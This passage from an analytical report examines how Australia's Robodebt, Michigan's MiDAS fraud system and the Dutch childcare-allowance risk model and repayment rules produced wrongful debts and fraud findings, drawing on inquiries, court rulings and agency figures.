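In 2009-10, under the manual process, about a quarter of the discrepancies that DHS followed up involved no debt. If the same share applies here, a person who gets a letter has a 75% chance of owing money. If 65% of the people who owe money don't reply, compared with 50% of those who owe nothing, then about 61% of people don't reply overall. The 65% and 50% rates are invented, but the overall rate they produce is close to the 60% in the pilot. Under these assumptions, silence raises the probability that a person owes money from 75% to about 80%. In a week with 20,000 letters, 2,500 of the people who didn't reply would owe nothing.

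The true share of cases without a debt was probably higher than a quarter. That figure comes from the highest-risk cases, and the Ombudsman thought the lower-risk cases left for the OCI might include a greater share of these. If people who owed money and people who didn't were equally likely to miss the letter, because they had moved or stopped checking myGov, silence would provide no information about whether someone had a debt.

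Even if a silent person owed something, DHS could not infer the amount from their silence. Silence may also have been most common where averaging was least reliable. People who had left benefits for a steady job were likely to have lost touch with Centrelink and to have earned most of their wages outside the period when they claimed. Ms B was in this position, and the OCI billed her for more than five times what she owed.

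The old procedure handled this uncertainty better. When a letter went unanswered, the officer concluded only that the information would have to come from somewhere else, and wrote to the employer.

### What staff said about their instructions

Before the launch in September 2016, DHS told its call centres that it preferred people to complete their reviews online. Many customer records included an instruction to refer callers to their online accounts. Staff were also supposed to give the compliance team's number to people who were struggling, but the Ombudsman's cases suggest that this did not happen consistently. Mr R, a casual worker, said that when he asked for help in person, an officer told him he could not have an appointment and would be directed to a computer.

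Compliance staff had little say in the design. One told their union that the OCI started without their team "ever having had the chance to look at it". In January 2017, a whistleblower with long experience at Centrelink reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied. The royal commission took DHS's later introduction of a manual check as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns. Ms H's experience fits the whistleblower's account, although officers in her case may simply have failed to look. DHS also already held information that changed the debt in two of the eight appeals completed during the pilot.

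Many staff could not explain the debts either. Mr J spent 47 minutes on the phone about a debt of $92.28, and an officer told him it looked like a mistake and he didn't need to do anything. He called again the same day to make sure, but after 20 minutes he still had no clear answer. Two days later DHS asked him to pay, and he spent 30 minutes on a third call. DHS eventually removed the debt after he told staff over the phone what he had earned. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the short-term workers DHS hired to handle the enquiries lacked the necessary expertise.

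The evidence about targets comes from more senior staff. Karen Harfield, the general manager responsible for customer compliance, told the royal commission that by about September 2016 she knew DHS was averaging the income of more people than it had intended. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports her evidence that senior staff resisted a major redesign because the government's budget targets required more reviews. The commission found that the scheme's decision-makers judged its success by the number of completed reviews and the savings. On the first measure, a review in which a computer averaged the income of someone who had not responded counted as much as one in which an officer had established what the person earned.

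### Could people correct the figures themselves?

DHS's main defence was that recipients could check the tax data and correct it. A deputy secretary, Ms Golightly, told the Senate inquiry that the department wanted to remove the need for anybody to go to employers, "so that it is easier". People usually know more about their own work history than an agency does, and DHS had always asked them first. The Ombudsman agreed it was reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, and found that the system could calculate a debt accurately if recipients entered the right income for each fortnight. DHS also let people submit new information as often as they liked under the OCI, and sometimes accepted figures over the phone without documents.

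But most people did not manage to correct anything, and by early 2017 about three-quarters of those subject to the OCI had debts calculated from averaged income. The pilot had given DHS good reason to expect this.

The system was difficult even for someone with evidence, as Ms D's case shows. She had payslips, her tax return and a diary of her hours, but she could not find out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The questions seemed to cover only her employers and her yearly total. She requested a reassessment online and received a text at 2 am the next day saying that the decision stood. A specialist used her payslips to correct the debt only after she had visited a Centrelink office and made another request.

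DHS launched the screens without testing them on recipients, which it had planned to do in 2017. When it redesigned them in February 2017, it worked with the government's Digital Transformation Agency and tested the changes on 26 people. The Ombudsman found the new screens easier to use, which suggests that DHS could have avoided some of the trouble cheaply.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman compared the OCI with Centrelink's fortnightly reporting tool and the tax office's E-tax, two online services that also relied on people to enter their own income. Both services asked about a recent period, and their users generally knew they might need to keep records and were usually still in contact with the agency. The OCI asked about income from years earlier. Centrelink had not warned people to keep evidence of it, and many were no longer Centrelink customers.

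The same staff pointed out that online forms often require users to answer the essential questions before continuing. The OCI let people leave fortnights blank and filled the gaps with averages. Requiring an entry for every fortnight would have alerted Mr S that a correct yearly total was not enough, but it would not have helped Ms B, who never saw the letter.

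## How Michigan's MiDAS system issued fraud findings automatically

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated an unanswered letter as proof of fraud, whereas DHS had treated one as proof of a debt. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's computer system, MiDAS, could flag a claim, send the claimant a questionnaire, issue a fraud finding and start taking the claimant's wages without any official handling the case. The agency later acknowledged that most cases in those years ran this way, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

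The best account of the rules comes from *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a lawsuit that five former claimants brought in 2017 against agency officials and the companies that worked on the system. The judges were mostly deciding whether the case could go to trial, so they often had to give the claimants the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts.

### What the agency ordered

According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeal court decision published by FindLaw, the agency wanted software to decide as much of each claim as possible. In 2011 it hired FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, to adapt an existing product. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project. Agency staff wrote "logic trees", branching rules that turn a fact such as a missed deadline into a decision, and FAST coded them.

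According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the agency took only part of CSG's advice. CSG wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. It suggested offering claimants fewer answers that pointed to an innocent mistake, and spreading earnings evenly over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. CSG also recommended telling claimants plainly in the questionnaire that it was about fraud and how much money was at stake, and having an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency adopted neither safeguard. Even under CSG's proposal, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject the system's decision, though apparently not to accept it.

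MiDAS cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), and the state's technology department said it was designed to work without human intervention. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the people the unemployment agency accused, reports in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) that the state laid off many of the agency's staff in favour of computerised processes.

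### How a case began

According to Judge Batchelder, who dissented from the 2023 decision, a case usually began in one of two ways. Sometimes a former employer objected to the claim, for example by reporting that the person had resigned, and the agency accepted the employer's account. In other cases MiDAS compared a person's benefits with their wages. Michigan assessed benefits by the week but had wage records only for whole quarters, so MiDAS divided each quarter's wages by 13. In Batchelder's example, a woman draws benefits in January and then earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no job.

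In February 2015 the agency issued a notice stating that Khadija Cole, one of the five who sued, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in spring 2014. That figure matches a quarterly total of about $9,535 divided by 13. The agency demanded $362 back for each week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole had claimed benefits throughout the quarter, so she may well have owed something, but no one could tell from the average in how many of the 13 weeks she had earned anything. She said she never received the notice and first learned of the fraud finding from a statement of debt in about summer 2016.

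MiDAS ran this comparison on everyone who had received benefits in the previous six years. Many had long since found work and had no reason to expect a letter from the agency, which sent it to the last address on file. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and nobody followed up. Claimants who had chosen email got a generic message telling them to check an online account they no longer used.

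### The questionnaire

The form MiDAS sent did not say what the agency suspected, or that the agency would treat a missing reply as fraud. The first of its two questions was whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The second asked why they believed they had been entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Batchelder lists the consequences of each answer.

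| Answer to the second question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Had not yet received the pay when reporting | Mistake, repay the benefit |
| Reported pay after deductions | Mistake, repay the benefit |
| Did not understand how to report earnings or the reason for leaving a job | Mistake, repay the benefit |
| Thought the employer reported earnings | Mistake, repay the benefit |
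| Someone else reported for the claimant | Fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
| Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

The form had no box for people who had met the conditions for the benefit. Most people claim unemployment benefits because they need money, so an honest person might well tick the first box, which gave needing money as the reason. MiDAS ignored any written explanation unless the person had ticked "Other". The manager who led the project testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the form.

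The form said the agency had to receive the reply within 10 calendar days of the mailing date, which included mailing time in both directions. The district court describes a 14-day limit for people who corresponded on paper. A federal investigation found that most automatic fraud findings came after people failed to reply.

### How silence became intent

MiDAS issued official findings that people had lied, although the district court found that it had no programming to determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency. Its logic trees used a missed deadline or a ticked box as a proxy for intent. Robodebt's system did not issue such findings, but it did add a 10% penalty that the law reserved for people without a reasonable excuse.

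Kristen Mendyk's case shows what could happen when a claimant didn't answer the agency's questionnaires. She received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. The agency mailed her questionnaires in July 2012 and November 2013, to an address where she said she no longer lived, and she answered neither. MiDAS issued three fraud findings against her in November 2013 and January 2014. By February 2014 she owed $32,748, consisting of $9,355 in benefits, a $22,702 penalty and interest.

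Mendyk later conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake. If she had received the second form and ticked the box for not understanding how to report earnings, the logic tree would have classed the overpayment as a mistake, so most of her bill was in effect a charge for not answering. She admitted fraud in a 2017 settlement during her bankruptcy, but it required her to pay only $6,793.70, less than the original overpayment, so her admission is weak evidence of what she intended in 2011.

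Someone who lied and then moved house would have been just as silent as Mendyk. The notices didn't help to distinguish them, because the agency told people that they had "intentionally misled" it without giving any evidence of intent. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) describes a 2016 appeal in which an administrative law judge raised this problem. The agency alleged that a man had misreported his earnings but never identified a false statement, and the judge pointed out that the man could have made a mistake. An appeals commission reversed the decision because it found that the judge had exceeded his authority.

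### Penalties and collection

A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times for overpayments of $500 or more. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, said that this was the highest penalty in the country and that most states charged 10% to 15%. Michigan's legislature has since cut the penalty to 100%. Interest ran at 1% a month, compounded daily. Batchelder calculated that this turns a $2,000 bill into $3,232 over four years. Because the search covered old claims, several years of interest could have built up before the person heard anything.

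MiDAS sent each finding in three separate letters, two of which had the same title but different contents. People had 30 days to appeal. The letters gave a phone number, but the state's Auditor General found that staff had failed to answer more than 90% of the calls. If a person didn't appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then took their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

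Michelle Davison learned of her fraud finding when she lost a tax refund. The post office had returned an earlier notice to the agency. She gave the agency a new address by phone a few weeks later, but it never resent the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in May 2017. Some people had more opportunity to find out, such as Patti Jo Cahoo, who admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

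Fraud findings also affected people who filed for bankruptcy, which normally cancels debts but can leave those obtained by fraud in place. According to Gerdes, the agency would ask the bankruptcy court to accept its finding as a final ruling so it would not have to prove fraud again. A judge refused in one 2016 case because there had been no hearing and the agency had not identified the examiner.

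Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Lawmakers took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. In August 2017 the agency promised refunds of $20.8 million to people it had cleared, partly from this fund, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The refunds were much smaller than the fund's growth, so either most of that growth came from penalties that the agency still considered valid, or the refunds were incomplete. Democrats in the state House complained that the agency had not explained how it calculated the refund figure.

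### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones, at first with the US Department of Labor. In that first review, it overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The review covered well under half of the system's findings, though Carr and Kohl both give 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

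The fuller review covered every unappealed fraud finding from the period (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Findings reviewed by August 2017 | Number | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided entirely by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
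| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

If the 40,195 automated findings include everything from the first review, the agency overturned about 74% of the rest, a lower share than in the first review. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through appeals. FOX 17 reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, although the other 92% include cases they modified or sent back to the agency.

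The 40,000 people usually described as falsely accused are the approximate number whose cases were under review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published that May. They include people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed. By August the number under review had risen to 49,910. If the overturned findings were spread evenly among these people, about 35,000 had at least one false finding.

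The agency said that in most of the fraud findings it reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but misclassified it as fraud. In other cases there may have been no overpayment, because the agency had attributed wages to weeks in which the person hadn't earned them.

### Did investigators make the findings more accurate?

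Differences other than human review may help explain the gap between 85% and 44%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that involved both agency staff and contact with the claimant, whereas most automatic findings came after the claimant had not responded. An investigator who had heard from the claimant had more information than the computer did. Cases that reached investigators may also have been stronger to begin with. Measuring the effect of review would require randomly assigning similar cases to the computer or to investigators, which the agency never did.

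Even when staff were involved, they didn't always judge the case. Employees could issue fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees. Hyon Pak had answered three of the agency's older paper questionnaires in 2012. In December 2014 an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases, but the system decided them, closing them as fraud about four hours later. In Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the file showed the word "batch", the label for automatic changes, beside steps that took seconds and happened between 8 pm and 1 am.

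The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own counts of automated and staff-assisted findings also changed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature in continuing efforts* (2017), published in February, listed about 22,000 automated findings and 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August the counts were 40,195 and 22,589. Some of the change may come from leaving out appealed cases and adding others, but it makes the distinction between the two categories look uncertain.

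The 44% does show that involving an investigator did not reliably prevent errors. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and overturned 6,872. Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of these reversals, so the staff on those cases had evidently failed to catch the computer's main error. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had no proof of this either when it accused them or when it cleared them.

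### The lawsuits

Claimants brought three main cases. The first, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in federal court in April 2015, four months before the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic findings. The parties settled in early 2017, and the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the agreement codified practices adopted after August 2015. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by computer. *Zynda* concerned only the state's future conduct, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* (2018), so claimants received no damages from it.

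The claimants in *Cahoo* sought damages for past harm. Courts gradually narrowed the case to one claim, that the defendants had deprived people of property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let the claimants represent everyone else the agency had accused, because the case depended on what notice each person had received. Its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) dismissed Pak's claim and the claims against three officials, but allowed the other four claimants to proceed against FAST, CSG, Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from April 2014.

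In June 2023 the federal appeals court ruled two to one that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judges disagreed about when the state had deprived the claimants of anything. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority, held that this happened when the agency took their money or refused them new benefits, months or years after the fraud findings. By then the agency had sent notices and offered an appeal, and no earlier case had clearly held that such notices were inadequate. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, thought the fraud finding itself was the deprivation because it imposed the debt and the penalty. She therefore counted only the questionnaire as notice, and thought a jury should decide whether it was adequate.

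Sutton wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that require judging intent, but added that he would have decided the case the same way if staff had done everything by hand. His reasoning relies heavily on an appeal that many people never knew they had. The majority accepted that unanswered phones and undelivered letters might shame the agency, but said nobody had offered evidence linking these failures to the two officials. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the court ruled.

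*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was more successful. Grant Bauserman sued in state court on 9 September 2015, according to a Michigan Supreme Court (2021) filing. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, but only for people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. In July 2022 it held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024.

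About 3,000 people shared the $20 million, an average of roughly $6,700 before any legal fees. The March 2015 cut-off excluded everyone whose money the state had begun taking during MiDAS's first 17 months. Some of them received refunds after the 2017 review, but refunds did not compensate people for losing a home or going bankrupt. The review also left nearly 19,000 fraud findings in place. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person had missed the 30-day deadline, even if they had never received the notice. Kohl also wrote that the agency was still taking wages from some people it had wrongly accused.

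## How the Dutch tax authority combined risk scores with full repayment

Most of Michigan's wrong fraud findings came from cases that no official had handled. In the Netherlands, an official handled every application that the tax authority's risk model selected, yet parents still received ruinous demands for money they should not have owed. The model helped determine whom officials examined, but the amount those parents had to repay depended mainly on a legal rule that the tax authority had adopted in 2009, before it had the model.

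### An allowance paid on an estimate

The Dutch childcare allowance reimburses part of what parents pay for formal childcare, and the rest is their own contribution. Parents with low incomes get the largest share of their costs back. About 583,000 households were receiving the allowance in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

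Parents apply based on circumstances that are very recent or still to come. The tax authority has to start paying within eight weeks, before it can check the claim. It makes a final award after the year ends and recovers anything it overpaid. As with Britain's former tax credits, a parent who earns more than expected can therefore end up in debt without doing anything wrong.

Until 2010 the authority prioritised paying on time over checking claims. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the full report of the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry, describes how this changed. Managers began to talk of systematic fraud in the summer of 2010, and in 2012 they started planning a way to check applications before the first payment. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were fraudulently obtaining Dutch allowances. A criminal group had brought them to the Netherlands,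 registered them at Dutch addresses and collected the money in their names.

Four days later, managers decided to speed up work on a risk model they were developing with the consultancy Deloitte. Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use over a long weekend, from 27 to 30 April. They wrote no functional design and did not assess how the model would affect people's privacy.

### How the model scored an application

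The risk classification model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before the authority paid childcare and rent allowances. It scored new applications and changes to existing ones. The benefits director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

The government explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, that data analysts and enforcement staff first drew on past experience to choose indicators they thought were associated with mistakes. The software then compared applications that staff had judged correct with others they had judged incorrect, and identified which indicators best separated the two groups. This produced a scorecard that gave points for each of a few dozen indicators, including income, being single, and the distance between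 home and the childcare provider. The points determined an application's risk score, which ranged from 0 to 1, and an application had to match several indicators to score highly.

The highest-scoring applications went to staff. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that staff received the top 100 each month, while the tax authority said they received, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. The figure of 100 can't be right for the whole period, because *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official count, lists 26,054 childcare cases from 2014 to 2019, or about 367 a month.

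A high score meant that an application resembled others that staff had marked as incorrect, not that the parent had lied. The 2024 inquiry found that the authority confused the two once the model was in use.

It is also unclear how well the model found mistakes. The inquiry concluded that nobody had tested the indicators for validity and reliability. The software kept recalculating the indicators' weights, but that only helps if the examples it learns from are good and recent. In 2016 Deloitte pointed out that the authority was not retraining the model regularly and that its staff did not understand the scores. Staff wrote to ask for documents in 18,306 childcare cases and received none in 7,946 of them. If staff marked those applications as incorrect and fed them back into the model, it would have learned partly to recognise people who don't answer letters.

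The inquiry committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked because the tax authority gave it training data for only two years, 2014 and 2019, and none of the results of the monthly runs.

### The use of nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Scorecards and training records obtained by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens show that it was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been included since 2013. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. The benefits director said not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself.

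Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreigners can receive the allowance only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model used citizenship as a crude proxy and had no indicator of lawful residence itself. This counted against every foreign parent, including the many who were entitled to the money. The regulator found that the authority could have used less intrusive information and that the indicator was discriminatory. The authority had already dropped it because citizenship no longer helped to predict mistakes when staff retrained the model in 2018.

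The regulator found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch and had no indicator for a second nationality, although writers often say that it singled out people with two nationalities. Bouwmeester (2023), for example, writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. Immigrants who had become Dutch could still score higher because the model used the age of a person's citizen service number, and a number issued long after birth usually means that its holder moved to the country later. A government analysis in 2022 found that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect.

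Elsewhere, the authority did misuse data on second nationalities. It kept the data in its main benefits system without any legal basis, and fraud investigators looked it up. In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this, for the citizenship indicator, and for using nationality to look for organised fraud.

### What the official could see

The staff member who received a selected case could look through the application, phone the parent or childcare provider, and ask for documents. But the system did not show which indicators had produced the score, and the tax authority told the regulator that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case".

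Officials couldn't see which indicators had raised a score, so they knew only that the software had rated the application as risky and had to check everything. If they had known that the distance to the nursery was the reason, they could have asked about it. They could also see the applicant's nationality in the benefits system, which limited any advantage of hiding from them that citizenship had counted against someone.

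Staff who reviewed the childcare cases left the allowance unchanged in 30% of them, raised it in 7%, reduced it in 24% and stopped it in 39%. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where they stopped it, they had sent one request for documents and no reminder, although some of those parents may have replied to that request.

The tax authority later studied whether staff had been harsher in cases selected by the model than in others, and found no sign that they had. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 from other checks. Employees who had never worked on the model's cases reviewed the files, and two outside professors validated the work. In the model's childcare cases, 221 parents had sent no reply or an incomplete one, and staff had reminded 71 of them. In the comparison group, staff had reminded 14 of 197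 such parents. Staff had also phoned parents or providers somewhat more often in the model's cases.

This offers limited reassurance because staff followed similar guidelines for both groups, so a rule that was too strict would have hurt both equally. The employees recorded which steps their colleagues had taken but did not judge whether any decision was right. The comparison group for rent allowance was also unsuitable because staff had often checked those people shortly before.

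### Other ways into an investigation

Officials also used a check called "high allowance, high risk", which selected applications from anyone claiming more than €20,000 a year. The authority had taken the idea from its work on sales tax. In childcare, however, the largest allowances go to parents with low incomes who need many hours of care, so the check tended to select the poorest parents. In the authority's figures for these selections, 82.3% of the highest-ranked group had a family income under €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the rest, and 86.9% were single, compared with 14%. A 2010 memo proposed refining the check with a points system. Its example gave 10 points for a foreign nationality but 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, and subtracted 50 for having savings or other assets.

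The group investigations, by contrast, concentrated on childcare agencies. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to find people who organised fraud on behalf of others. If the team suspected an agency, every family that used it could come under suspicion, whatever was in their own applications. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who testified to the 2024 inquiry, said her allowance stopped at once, without a letter or a phone call. When she later read her file, she found notes of conversations between staff and the fraud team about parents at her nursery. She described the approach as punishing the parents and setting everything to zero. An internal legal memorandum criticised the authority's conduct in one such investigation in 2017.

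The tax authority also used nationality more directly than the model did. In July 2013 an official requested a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot a sudden rise in any group. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish how often anyone ran the count, because the employee responsible had deleted the queries, citing privacy rules. In two investigations, the tax authority retrieved the nationality data of all applicants from a particular country after receiving a tip about fraud.

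The routes overlapped because the CAF team checked whether a tip involved many applicants with high scores, although it did not use the model to choose its targets. The government told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations had not used the model, and corrected the statement four months later. The authority also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that this had not led directly to cuts in anyone's allowance.

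The model selected 20,022 childcare applicants between 2014 and 2019. By early 2024 the government's compensation office had recognised 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal, though some of these may have lost their money because of another check. The count excludes 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and families selected through group investigations or the €20,000 threshold, so it cannot show which route caused the most harm.

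### How a small gap cost the whole allowance

The law made the allowance depend on a family's means and its childcare costs. It also required a written contract with the provider, with details such as the hourly rate and the child's date of birth. It did not specify what should happen to parents who met most but not all of the conditions.

In a December 2009 memo, a tax official considered whether parents who did not pay their own contribution were still entitled to any childcare allowance. Some parents paid nothing themselves, often because their childminder accepted the allowance as full payment. The official's first argument relied on the dictionary meaning of "contribution". The law calls the allowance a contribution towards costs, so the official reasoned that a parent who bears no costs cannot receive one.

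The second argument was mathematical. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers 80%, or €9,600. If the parent never pays the other €2,400, the true cost was only €9,600, and 80% of that is €7,680. The parent now has a smaller contribution to make. If they don't pay that either, the cost falls again, and so does the allowance. With a cost of C and a reimbursement rate of s, the allowance after n recalculations is:

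s × sⁿ × C

This amount shrinks towards zero. In the example, it takes 27 rounds to fall below €24, the smallest amount the authority paid out. The memo's conclusion was that the parent was entitled to nothing.

The argument goes wrong after the first round because later calculations don't change the €9,600 that the childminder actually received. If the authority recalculates the allowance as €7,680 and the parent repays the difference of €1,920, the parent has paid exactly 20% of the true cost, as the law required, and no further recalculation is needed.

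The state's lawyers were more cautious. They thought the authority had to consider the circumstances of each case, but could defend provisionally setting the allowance to zero if parents then had a chance to prove their costs. The authority chose to cancel the whole allowance of anyone who could not show that they had paid their full contribution. The inquiry found that even a missing signature or a wrong date of birth could lead to cancellation.

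A second rule, Article 26 of the general benefits act, turned the cancelled allowance into a debt by stating that a person owed the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". Full repayment causes little trouble if the authority has lowered an allowance by €400, but it is disastrous if the authority has lowered it to zero, because the person must then repay the whole allowance.

For example, a mother might have the same €12,000 in costs and a €9,600 allowance, close to the average of €9,971 in the cases the model selected. She pays her contribution but has lost the receipt for one €500 payment.

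| | In proportion to proven costs | All or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs accepted | €11,500 | None |
| Allowance due at 80% | €9,200 | €0 |
| To repay | €400 | €9,600 |

The missing receipt costs her 24 times as much under the second rule, and she would owe €28,800 if she had the same problem three years running. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, debts could pass €100,000, and the inquiry's chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 within a short time. One witness told the inquiry that he had gone to work at 14 because his family would otherwise have had nothing to eat.

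### Why some parents could not pay in instalments

People who had to repay allowances could normally do so in 24 monthly instalments, which would be €400 a month for the mother in the example. The rules excluded anyone whose debt arose from their own intent or gross negligence, presumably because the government saw no reason to be lenient with people who had cheated. A parent labelled this way had to repay the full €9,600 at once.

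The 2024 inquiry found that the distinction between fraud and mistakes had disappeared in practice. The label would have been defensible if the authority had first looked carefully at what the parent knew and intended. The all-or-nothing rule made the loss of this distinction more damaging, because it turned small errors into large debts, which look more suspicious than small ones. About one in ten of the childcare applicants whom the model selected, 2,023 in all, later received the label. The authority fined only 92. It therefore seems to have been much more willing to treat parents as culpable when it collected debts than when it had to justify a penalty.

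### The Council of State

Parents could appeal as far as the Council of State, the highest court for disputes over allowances. In a 2008 case about rent allowance, it had ruled that article 26 left the tax authority no discretion. On 24 August 2011 it also accepted the authority's reading of the childcare law, in the case of a parent whose records were inconsistent. From December 2012 it applied the same reading to parents who had accounted for part of their costs.

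In October 2012, officials warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, that full repayment would leave many clients of one childminding agency owing one or two times their annual salary. Weekers agreed to recover only the unpaid contributions. Two days later the court upheld the authority's position, and officials then advised that the law required full recovery. The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the childcare law, declined to change it. Recovery began in June 2013.

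The court held this view until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could award an allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had proved and could consider hardship when recovering money. The wording of the law it had relied on had not changed. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the Council of State apologised to parents in 2021.

### What the two inquiries concluded

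Parliament's first inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020. The inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that officials had misled parliament or withheld information from it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

The second inquiry, in 2024, looked for causes and spread the blame much more widely. It held parliament responsible for passing bad laws and then failing to repair them, the courts for ignoring consequences they knew about, and journalists for helping to drive demand for tougher treatment. The official English summary, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), also criticises how the government funded enforcement. Agencies justified spending on fraud control by the money it would bring in, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.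 The committee recommended abolishing the allowance system and warned that the same thing could happen again.

### How much was the algorithm to blame?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) puts the model near the centre of the scandal. It says that parents selected by the system had their benefits suspended and were investigated, while the authority had to recover enough money to justify the cost of its data-driven methods. Bouwmeester also treats the algorithm as the basis of the authority's fraud policy, and writes that about 26,000 people were falsely branded as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018.

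The model was probably not the main cause of the harm. The authority was already making large recoveries between 2008 and 2010, and it adopted the all-or-nothing rule more than three years before the model existed. The model had selected 4,451 of the recognised victims, about a tenth of the 44,000 people who eventually received compensation. Selection also did not automatically suspend a payment. New applicants had to wait for their money, but parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until an official had finished the review.

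Still, the model did harm of its own. It sent foreigners, single parents and people on low incomes to an official more often than others, sometimes repeatedly, and the official's check exposed them to the repayment rule. Choosing the same number of applications at random would have spread that burden more fairly, but a parent with a missing receipt would have lost just as much. If the authority had kept the model and dropped the all-or-nothing rule, the mother in the example would have had some paperwork and a bill for €400. The rule therefore seems to have caused most of the financial damage, and the model made it fall more heavily on people who were poor or foreign.

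### Compensation and the dispute over who was a victim

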